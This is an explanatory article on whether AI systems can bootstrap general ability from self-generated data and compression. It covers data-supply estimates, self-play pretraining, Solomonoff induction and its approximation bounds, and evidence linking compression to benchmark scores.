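# Whether self-generated data and compression can bootstrap general AI capability

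## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models learn most of what they can do from text that people wrote. Developers collect web pages, books and code, train a neural network to continue them, and get a system that can translate, answer questions and write programs. Researchers have long asked whether an AI system could supply its own training data. The system would generate or find data, learn to compress it, and use what it had learned to produce better data, round after round. It remains unclear whether this process would lead to general ability, meaning competence across many kinds of task and data, or whether the system would run out of new things to learn.

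Natural data are recordings of people or the world, such as text, images, sound or DNA. Self-generated data come from the learning system or from a program that the system chooses. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually begin with a long phase of next-token prediction on broad data, called pre-training.

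The question has become practical because human text is running short. The newest full estimate of the stock is the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). It puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, or some 400 trillion English words, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. A summary by the research group Epoch AI, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for text too poor to train on and for repeated passes over the rest. The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach the effective stock in about four years; the projection runs from 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public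 text, and on that count training sets are already near the limit. New writing won't make up the shortage, since web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pre-training quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Generated data is the obvious substitute, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for the shortage in pre-training.

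### The loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The system generates data or finds some.
2. Some procedure selects the part worth training on.
3. A model trains to predict what remains.
4. The improved model generates or searches again.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) gives a small working example. It starts with two networks, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs that print strings of bytes when run, and the learner trains to predict those bytes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator for programs whose output moves the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Selection happens mostly through this reward. A useless program still reaches the learner once, but the generator writes fewer like it afterwards.

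Other descriptions divide the cycle slightly differently. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) divide it into data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation and "inference refinement", where a model improves its answers by search or self-correction while its weights stay fixed. Evaluation runs alongside all four. In *Software²*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Minqi Jiang describes the first two steps as a search through all data-generating programs for those from which the current model would learn most. Jiang credits earlier forms of the idea to the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Jeff Clune.

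Jiang also saw a difficulty in selecting data. A model may learn a lot from data that is irrelevant to any task people care about, which is a reason to keep the search close to realistic tasks. But that restriction would also exclude strange, seemingly useless tasks that may be stepping stones to useful ones. Jiang left open how much knowledge of the world to build into the search. The answer affects what a success would prove, since a loop that works because its designer confined it to sensible tasks has had outside help.

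Finding data is no longer fully distinct from generating it, because a system that searches the web for new human text will also collect a good deal of model output. According to an analysis by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that self-generated data can bootstrap general ability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

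The boldest version starts from no natural data. Cowsik and colleagues test this version with two networks, neither of which trains on natural text, images or sound. (They did use the learner's performance on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, which they acknowledge let in limited information from natural data.) They concede that a system built this way cannot learn contingent information, such as the name of a capital city or the boiling point of a liquid, which could have been otherwise and has to come from the world. It might still acquire universal structure from computation alone, meaning patterns such as copying, recursion and nesting that recur across many kinds of data.

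The phrase "zero data" doesn't reliably indicate that a paper is about this version. In self-play, a model sets its own tasks or acts as its own opponent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes zero-data self-play as starting "from nothing but a base model". But a base model is a network already pre-trained, normally on an enormous amount of human text. Such an experiment may show that a model can refine or recombine what it learned from people, but it can't show that the human text was unnecessary.

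A more modest version of the question is how much further a model can improve by reworking a fixed stock of human text. In the system described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), generators rephrase each document or recast it in another form, such as a question and answer, and a new model trains on both the originals and the rewrites. When that model stops improving, reinforcement learning steers the generators towards material it has not yet learned, and the cycle repeats. A reward for faithfulness to the source document is meant to keep out outside facts. The system still relies on data from outside the fixed stock, though. Both generators start as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a language model already trained on human text, and the judge of faithfulness for the recast documents was trained on labels from Google's Gemini.

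Another version allows outside correction, for example from a checker, a procedure outside the model that decides whether an output is right. Proof checkers, unit tests (small programs that test other programs) and the rules of a game are all checkers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in mathematics and programming, models can propose solutions, check them and train on the results. It warns that where answers are hard to verify, as in creative writing or strategic planning, generated data risks model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. An environment that reacts to a model's actions can also provide correction. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers may get past the data shortage "relatively smoothly" with self-generated data, by which they mean data from interaction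 with simulations and the real world. Their view therefore lends little support to the claim that a model can bootstrap from its own output alone.

"Closed loop" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means repeatedly training a system on its own output, with no new data or correction from outside. But Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the improvements, and Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement even if it relies on teacher models or verifiers, as long as it runs automatically. Under either definition, a fully autonomous system could still receive outside correction in every round.

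### Prediction and compression

Compression comes into the question because predicting data well and compressing it well are the same task. Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Somebody who knew nothing about the source would spend two bits on each symbol. Somebody who knew the probabilities would give the shortest codewords to the commonest symbols:

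| Symbol | Probability | Uniform code | Matched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The ideal codeword for a symbol of probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits long, and the matched code hits that length exactly. Its average cost is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

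The message ABACABAD, in which the symbols turn up in just these proportions, takes 14 bits under the matched code and 16 under the uniform one. The difference of 0.25 bits per symbol is the KL divergence between the true distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ behind the uniform code, that is, the extra bits one pays for encoding data from $P$ with a code built for $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac18(-1)+\tfrac18(-1)=0.25.$$

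A code based on a confident but wrong prediction uses more bits than one based on no prediction. A code that wrongly treated D as the most common symbol, with lengths of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits for A, B, C and D, would average 2.625 bits per symbol, compared with 2 bits for a code that treated all four symbols as equally likely.

A language model's probabilities define a code in the same way. Its loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data, so a lower loss means better compression. Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2 like 1/8, but arithmetic coding, a standard technique, brings a whole message within about two bits of its ideal length. A code also defines probabilities, since a codeword of $n$ bits amounts to a prediction with probability $2^{-n}$. In the example, no model can average below 1.75 bits, because that is the source's inherent unpredictability.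 Training can only reduce the KL divergence, which is the excess over 1.75 bits.

A system that writes its own data can make its loss almost anything. If it prints only the letter A, the loss soon falls to zero, and if it flips coins, the loss stays at one bit per flip. The learner gains nothing in either case. So only the loss on data the system didn't write is relevant to general ability.

The four-symbol code exploits only frequencies, but data can have other kinds of structure. In the million-digit string 010101…, each digit occurs half the time, so a code based only on frequencies saves nothing, yet a one-line program can print the whole string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length is tiny for the alternating string but almost certainly close to a million bits for a million coin flips, because they have no pattern that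 a shorter program could use.

A program's length depends on its language, so the definition fixes a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Switching to a different universal machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. Cowsik and colleagues use a very small machine, with a tape of byte-sized cells and eight basic instructions. On it, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2 to it. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, wrapping back to 1 after 255. At three bits per instruction, the program takes 18 bits, while the first 4,096 bytes of its output take 32,768 bits uncompressed. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so it serves as an ideal, like Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that weighs every program consistent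 with the data.

### How researchers measure general ability

A zero-shot test uses a kind of data or task that the model never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues measure zero-shot loss on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, all in bits per byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so a model that gave each value equal probability would score 8 bits per byte.

They also test in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. A model might see several pairs of numbers, each followed by its sum, and then have to give the sum of a new pair. The six tasks are adding, finding the larger number, finding the smaller number, reversing a string, looking up an item seen earlier, and simulating a stack (a list in which the last item in is the first out).

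Yu and Xiong instead report average accuracy on nine benchmarks, which are sets of questions about science, common sense and everyday situations. They also call their scores "zero-shot", but in the narrower sense that the prompt contains no worked examples, as the model was already trained on plenty of English web text.

Doing better on one of these measures doesn't guarantee doing better on the others. For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained other models on strings from artificial grammars, which have the nested structure of language without its content. Those models reached a lower loss on text and code than the self-play models. But on the six in-context tasks, they were strong at looking up an earlier item and weak at the other five, while the self-play models improved on all six. Loss is an average over every byte, so a skill that matters at only a few bytes hardly changes it.

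Benchmarks also test factual knowledge. A model trained without natural data could become very good at inferring rules from examples and still fail a school science quiz, because its training included nothing about the world. High scores also need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software.

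Jiang's essay in The Gradient defines generality without picking a single measure. Model A is more general than model B within some domain if A beats B on at least one task and at least matches it on all the others. This strict standard leaves many pairs of models unranked. For example, the grammar-trained models predict text and code better, while the self-play models predict images, music and speech better, so neither group is more general than the other.

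## Why might learning to compress data produce general ability?

A learner that compresses English well has learned something about English, but it may still be poor at DNA or chess. For compression to produce general ability, a single learner would have to predict data from almost any source after seeing a modest amount of it. Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964 and proved a limit on its total error in 1978. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, that limit is the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

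### Solomonoff induction

The method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Take a universal Turing machine that reads programs made of 0s and 1s. Prediction then works as follows:

1. Give every program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
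3. Let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol, each in proportion to its weight.
4. When the next symbol arrives, go back to step 2.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Adding up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the string $x$ gives Solomonoff's prior,

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the machine $U$, running program $p$, prints something that starts with $x$. The vote gives the next symbol $a$ a probability of $M(xa)/M(x)$.

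Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever, so it predicts 0 next. A 14-bit program alternates for eight digits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so their combined prediction gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the next digit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one remains.

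This voting is also a form of compression. The shortest program for $x$, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to $M(x)$, so a code built from $M$ needs at most about $K(x)$ bits to encode $x$.

If a program of $N$ bits generates the data, the favoured symbol can be wrong at most $N$ times. Each error eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's weight of $2^{-N}$, so it can halve at most $N$ times.

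Many sources are random, and there the predictor has to find the right probabilities. Call any source of data an environment, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for the environment $\mu$. For every computable $\mu$, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) set out in *Learning Universal Predictors*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_a\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

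The left side adds up the squared gaps between predicted and true probabilities over an infinite sequence, averaged over the data that $\mu$ might produce. The right side is a fixed number, about 13.9 for an environment of 20 bits.

The vote includes the true environment with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so coding the data with $M$ takes at most about $K(\mu)$ bits more than coding them with the true probabilities, however long the sequence. At each step the squared error is at most $\ln 2$ times the KL divergence in bits, which gives the bound.

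The method is general in the sense that the bound covers every computable environment without tuning. But an environment's complexity includes its contingent facts, which the learner can discover only by seeing data from that environment.

### Why nobody can run it

The vote involves infinitely many programs, and some of them loop forever without printing anything more. No algorithm can tell in general which programs will loop this way, a limitation that follows from the halting problem.

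No algorithm can learn to predict every computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and prints whichever symbol it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, and its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next symbol more than a 50% chance, no matter how much of the sequence it sees. In practice, it matters which patterns a learner fails on.

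### Adding action

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to choosing actions. At each step it considers every course of action, uses a version of Solomonoff's method to predict the observations and rewards that would follow, and takes the first action of the course with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is uncomputable, but researchers have built restricted versions, including one that learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without game-specific programming.

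Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that learning to predict records of other people's behaviour is not enough for a model to act well. A model trained this way may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. For example, a model trained on transcripts in which doctors' diagnoses are nearly always right may write a diagnosis and then continue as though the patient has that disease, because in its training data a written diagnosis was good evidence of one. This is a hazard for a system that learns from its own output. Ortega proposes that the agent count its own actions as choices and update its beliefs only on the world's responses. As of May 2026, no experiment had tested this remedy.

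### Franz's recursive compression

Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, turned the theory into a research proposal. Franz reasoned that if finding short programs for data solves prediction, then the main task in building general AI is to build a general compressor. The compressor should handle every simple string before moving on to complex ones. To measure progress, researchers would run all programs up to some length for a limited time, collect the outputs, and compare the compressor's program for each output with the best one known.

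The compressor is recursive because it compresses its own output. Franz's example is a string of 1,024 digits, all 0s except for ten blocks of 1s. Listing each block's start and length takes 20 numbers of 10 bits each, or 200 bits, which saves 80.4% if one ignores the length of the decoding program. If the blocks start at positions 100, 200, 300 and so on, and each is four digits long, that list can itself be compressed to two numbers, and the saving rises to 98%.

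This recursion produces no new data, unlike the loop of generating data and learning from them, and it stops when the description has no regularity left. Franz also had no general method for finding the regularities. Franz noted that the first few digits of π may not contain enough information to identify π without knowledge about trigonometric functions. So even a good compressor may need knowledge that isn't in the string.

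### How a neural network could approximate the ideal

A neural network might approximate Solomonoff's predictor without searching through programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed this approach, building on earlier work on networks that learn from many tasks.

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The sequences are not labeled by coin. To get the lowest possible average loss, the network must assign heads a probability of 50% on the first flip, 82% after one head and 89% after two. After one head, the first coin is nine times as likely as the second, so the probability of another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

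These are the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all the sources and gives more weight to those that fit the data so far. If a share $w_\nu$ of the training sequences comes from source $\nu$, the mixture is $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. The average loss of any predictor $\rho$ over whole sequences is

$$L(\rho)=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The KL divergence is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$, so lowering the loss pushes the network towards the mixture. Its weights stay fixed after training, which means that it has to work out the source from the sequence in front of it. In-context learning is thus something that the training objective rewards directly.

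Training on a broader set of sources produces a more general learner. If the sources are all programs, each weighted by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length, the mixture is Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled from an approximation to this mixture by running random bits as programs on a universal machine, with caps on program length, running time and output length. The approximation approaches Solomonoff's mixture as the caps rise. In small experiments, networks trained on such data transferred some of what they learned to other tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that the programs need not come from fair coin flips. The mixture is still universal if some programs are much more likely than others, provided every finite program has positive probability and every infinite one has probability zero. This allows for a generator that learns what to write, like the one in Cowsik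 and colleagues' system.

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary pre-training. They argue that human text, code and mathematics come from so many kinds of process that together they form a heavily biased but roughly universal mixture. Nobody has measured how close to universal it is, and they concede that even defining a "task" in internet text is hard. The evidence is better for small problems, where researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Networks trained to predict a coin whose bias changed at unknown times had a total loss over 256 flips within about a hundredth of a bit of the exact method's. Tests of large language models have found systematic departures from Bayesian behaviour, so they fit the theory less well.

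A perfect fit to the training data doesn't determine what a network does on new inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These observations fit $19^{16}$ functions, which divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns 0 for 0, but $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits the observations and returns 9.

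Without a prior preference for some functions over others, the data give no reason to choose among them. Past experience can't justify that preference, because the same counting argument applies to generalizing from old problems to new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore conclude that when networks trained on random programs do well on unseen inputs, the preferences built into the network and its training method must partly explain their success.

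### The cost of a near miss

Solomonoff's guarantee is for the exact mixture, and a trained network only comes close. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what the difference can cost. Let $\rho$ be a predictor whose average loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above the ideal, so that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\le\eta$. In an environment of complexity $K$, its total squared error is at most of order

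$$K+\eta\,2^{K}.$$

They also proved that no better general bound is possible. For any $\eta$ above zero, there are infinitely many environments in which some predictor this close to the ideal has an error of that order.

If $\eta=0.01$ and $K=20$, the ideal predictor's error is at most about 20, ignoring constant factors, while the added penalty is $0.01\times 2^{20}$, or about 10,500. At this $\eta$, the penalty overtakes the original term at around $K=10$ and doubles with every further bit of complexity. An $\eta$ of 0.01 is also demanding because it limits the total shortfall over the whole sequence. A model that falls short by a thousandth of a bit per token reaches that limit after ten tokens.

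The proof relies on errors that barely affect the training loss. Suppose an environment prints a particular random-looking opening and then zeros forever, and the mixture gives that opening a probability of $q=2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A predictor can match the ideal one everywhere except just after this opening, where it replaces the next $N$ predictions with 50/50 guesses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and a sequence from the mixture reaches it with a probability of at most $q$. The expected added loss is therefore at most $qN$ bits, so a limit of 0.01 bits allows 10,485 bad predictions.

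In the chosen environment, the predictor reaches every one of them. It assigns probability 1/2 to each of more than 10,000 consecutive zeros, and the squared error of 1/2 on each adds up to about 5,240.

Li and Teng show that the average excess error is much smaller, at most $\eta\ln 2$ (about 0.007 here), if environments turn up as often as they do in training. The two results are consistent because an error of 5,240 in an environment that turns up one time in a million adds only 0.005 to the average. A model can therefore score close to the ideal on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare task.

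How much this matters for real networks is less clear. The proof shows that such bad predictors exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, and a real network's errors may be spread far more evenly. Still, if an opening appears in only one of every million training sequences, the network gets little correction on what follows it, so it may still predict poorly in rare environments.

The result has a direct bearing on the choice of training data. If a family of tasks makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training mixture, the extra error on that family, compared with a predictor made for it, is at most of order

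$$\log_2\frac1\lambda+\frac{\eta}{\lambda}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and a share of one in a million, the two terms are about 20 and 10,000. Raising the share to one tenth reduces them to about 3.3 and 0.1. Li and Teng conclude that developers should give important but rare tasks more weight, through targeted sampling or generated data. They conclude that mixing real-world data with the output of random programs makes sense for the same reason. The calculation assumes that the network fits the new mixture as closely as it fitted the old one.

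Random programs cover every computable environment in principle, but they give most of them very little weight. Someone has to decide which environments deserve more, and a loop that starts from nothing, with no contact with the world, has no information about which tasks people will care about. Li and Teng also suggest training on the worst-performing category of task instead of the average, but that requires someone to label the categories.

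### Which machine, and how long may it run?

The choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and changing it can shift complexities by a constant of any size. One could build a machine on which a one-bit program prints all of *Hamlet*. Sterkenburg concludes that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some universal machine and some set of limits. Calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction therefore conveys very little unless one specifies the machine, and the reasons for preferring one machine have to come from outside the theory.

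The choice of machine also matters more for approximate predictors. If the complexities on two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, Li and Teng's bound for training on one machine and testing on the other contains a term of order $4^c\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $c=10$, that term is again about 10,500.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists. They propose measuring a program's length relative to everything a learner already has, such as software, stored data or trained weights. The text of *Hamlet* is then simple for anyone who can look it up. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction that starts with these resources only to the extent that the predictor's code contains extra information about the data. They also prove that no small program can create such information, even with random numbers.

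This reply makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but the result now depends on what the learner starts with. A pre-trained model already has a great deal of human text in its weights, while a network with random weights has little beyond its architecture. Generating all possible data doesn't make up for this difference. Ebtekar and colleagues point to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to a particular book are generally as long as the book.

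Another problem is that Solomonoff's weights ignore running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching through every possible game is short, but no computer could finish running it. Franz's progress measure instead uses Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so each doubling of time adds one bit. Grau-Moya and colleagues cut off slow programs at a fixed number of steps. Both methods change the ideal that the learner approximates to one that favours fast programs, so the learner may miss patterns that take long to compute.

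Finding a good program also takes time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives the time for a universal search as about $2^{\ell}T$, where $\ell$ is the length of the solution's description in bits and $T is its running time. The search therefore takes about a million times the solution's own running time for 20 bits, and about a trillion times for 40 bits. Learning can reduce the exponent. If a routine recurs in successful programs, the learner can give it a short name, and each bit saved halves the search time for later programs that use it. A system could in principle speed up its own searches this way by solving problems it generates, as long as later problems need the same routines.

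## Are better compressors more capable in practice?

Solomonoff induction links compression to general ability, but no computer can run it, so the link needs evidence from real models. Researchers have compared how well models compress with how well they do on benchmarks, and built a system that solves puzzles by compression alone.

### A text model that compresses images and speech

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model trained on text could compress other kinds of data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, they used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, trained on web text, books and code. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut it into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and fed each piece to the model as if it were text. Arithmetic coding turned the model's predictions into a compressed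 file. Because the weights stayed fixed, the model could pick up the patterns in pixels or sound waves only through in-context learning.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. Gzip is a general-purpose compressor that exploits repeated strings and common characters, PNG is an image format, and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
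| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small network, with 3.2 million weights, easily beat gzip on Wikipedia but more than doubled the size of images and speech, because it made confident predictions that suited text and were wrong for other data. Compressing one kind of data well therefore doesn't imply compressing others well. Delétang and colleagues attribute the larger models' success to stronger in-context learning.

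The last row differs because whoever decompresses the file also needs the model, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, or 140 times the size of the data. At these rates, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before it beat LZMA2, a stronger general-purpose compressor that reduces the Wikipedia file to 23.0% of its original size. A fixed amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bits than they save.

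The sender and receiver can avoid most of this overhead by both training the same network from scratch as the data arrive. The sender then has to transmit only the training program, not the weights. Delétang and colleagues mention this method but didn't use it, because it would have required training the large models during both compression and decompression. Their raw figures are good evidence that skills learned from text transfer to other data, but they don't show that Chinchilla found a shorter total description of the images.

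The result for sound has held up only in part. Delétang and colleagues used recordings with 8 bits per sample, while CDs use 16. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested a smaller text model, Llama 2 7B, on twelve sets of audio, and it compressed all but one less than FLAC did. In the 2023 tests, the same model had compressed LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, more than FLAC. With 16-bit samples from that collection, it reduced the files to about 61% of their size, while FLAC reduced them to about 57%. Networks that Long and colleagues trained on audio compressed better than FLAC at 8 and 16 bits but not at 24, possibly because the lowest bits are mostly noise.

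### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, launched a prize in 2006 for compressing a fixed extract of English Wikipedia. The extract is now the first billion bytes of a copy made in March 2006, the same file that Delétang and colleagues used. The prize is based on the idea that compressing human knowledge well requires something like understanding it. An entry's size includes the size of its decompression program, so nobody can win by hiding the text in the program.

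Better prediction greatly improves compression of Wikipedia text. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), compressors based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, need 0.85 bits for each byte, while gzip needs 2.58.

But the contest doesn't test whether a winning program can do anything else. The small network in the table, for example, would compress the prize file respectably but is useless on images. The contest also counts the program's size, which rules out the models with the broadest abilities. Chinchilla's weights alone are 140 times as large as the file, so a contest on one gigabyte favours a different kind of system from the large models developers went on to build.

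### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 publicly available models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected roughly 100 million characters or more for each area, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They chose text from June to October 2023, the newest they could get, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens at a time, because more context would have made compression easier.

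Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the fitted line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The relationship also held for models with quite different architectures.

The relationship between compression and test scores depended on the text compressed. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. Compression of one arbitrary text is therefore a poor measure of general ability.

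Alibaba's three Qwen models also scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They assigned suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions, which suggested that they had seen the questions in training. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but it also removes cases where compression predicted scores poorly.

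Later work on programming supports the general relationship, but not that it is linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the earlier programming test with newer code models and found no clear correlation, partly because many models failed to answer in the right format. StarCoder2-3B, for example, left 136 answers empty on one benchmark. Xuyang and colleagues then briefly trained each model on at most 4,995 correctly formatted examples, after which StarCoder2-3B left only one answer empty. They also added benchmarks for more programming languages and for tasks such as repairing and explaining code.

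With these changes the correlation returned, but it was now between bits per character and the logarithm of the score (−0.956). On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so a small gain in compression raises a strong model's score more than a weak one's. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw only a short stretch of the curve, which looks nearly straight. But Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, and the fit was noticeably worse for individual tasks and for the database language SQL.

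Other researchers have begun to build on the correlation. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the idea from models alone to systems that use tools and search. This matters because Huang and colleagues tested only base models. Further training to answer questions or follow instructions makes a model more useful but less suited to predicting arbitrary text.

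### Solving puzzles by compression alone

A correlation across finished models can't show whether compression would produce an ability without a large stock of human text. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tried to find out with CompressARC, a system inspired by the Hutter Prize. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule turning an input grid into an output grid, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. A rule might shift every object one cell to the right, or colour each box according to its position.

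CompressARC starts afresh on every puzzle with a network of 76,000 random weights, and trains on nothing but that puzzle. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest total description. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a set of random numbers from a distribution that training can adjust. They serve as a code for the puzzle.
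2. Pass them through the network, which gives a probability for every colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing answer.
3. Add up two costs in bits. One is the KL divergence between the adjusted distribution and a standard bell curve, which measures how much information the code carries. The other is the loss on the known grids, which measures how many bits it would take to correct the network's predictions. The missing grid adds no cost, because any content is acceptable there.
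4. Adjust the distribution and the weights to lower the total, and repeat 2,000 times.
5. Read off the network's output for the missing grid. The benchmark allows two guesses.

Storing a rule once and using it for all the known grids makes the code shorter than copying them in cell by cell. The same rule then fills in the missing grid.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. The network had placed the lines correctly after 50 steps and was giving most boxes the right colour by step 350. At the end, only 4 of the 18 parts of the code still held information, and they recorded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. Liao and Gu call this a lucky run, because in some repeats one of those four parts lost its information, and the system then usually failed.

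CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. An ordinary image-processing network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the annual competition built on these puzzles, CompressARC ran on a single consumer graphics card and won third prize for papers.

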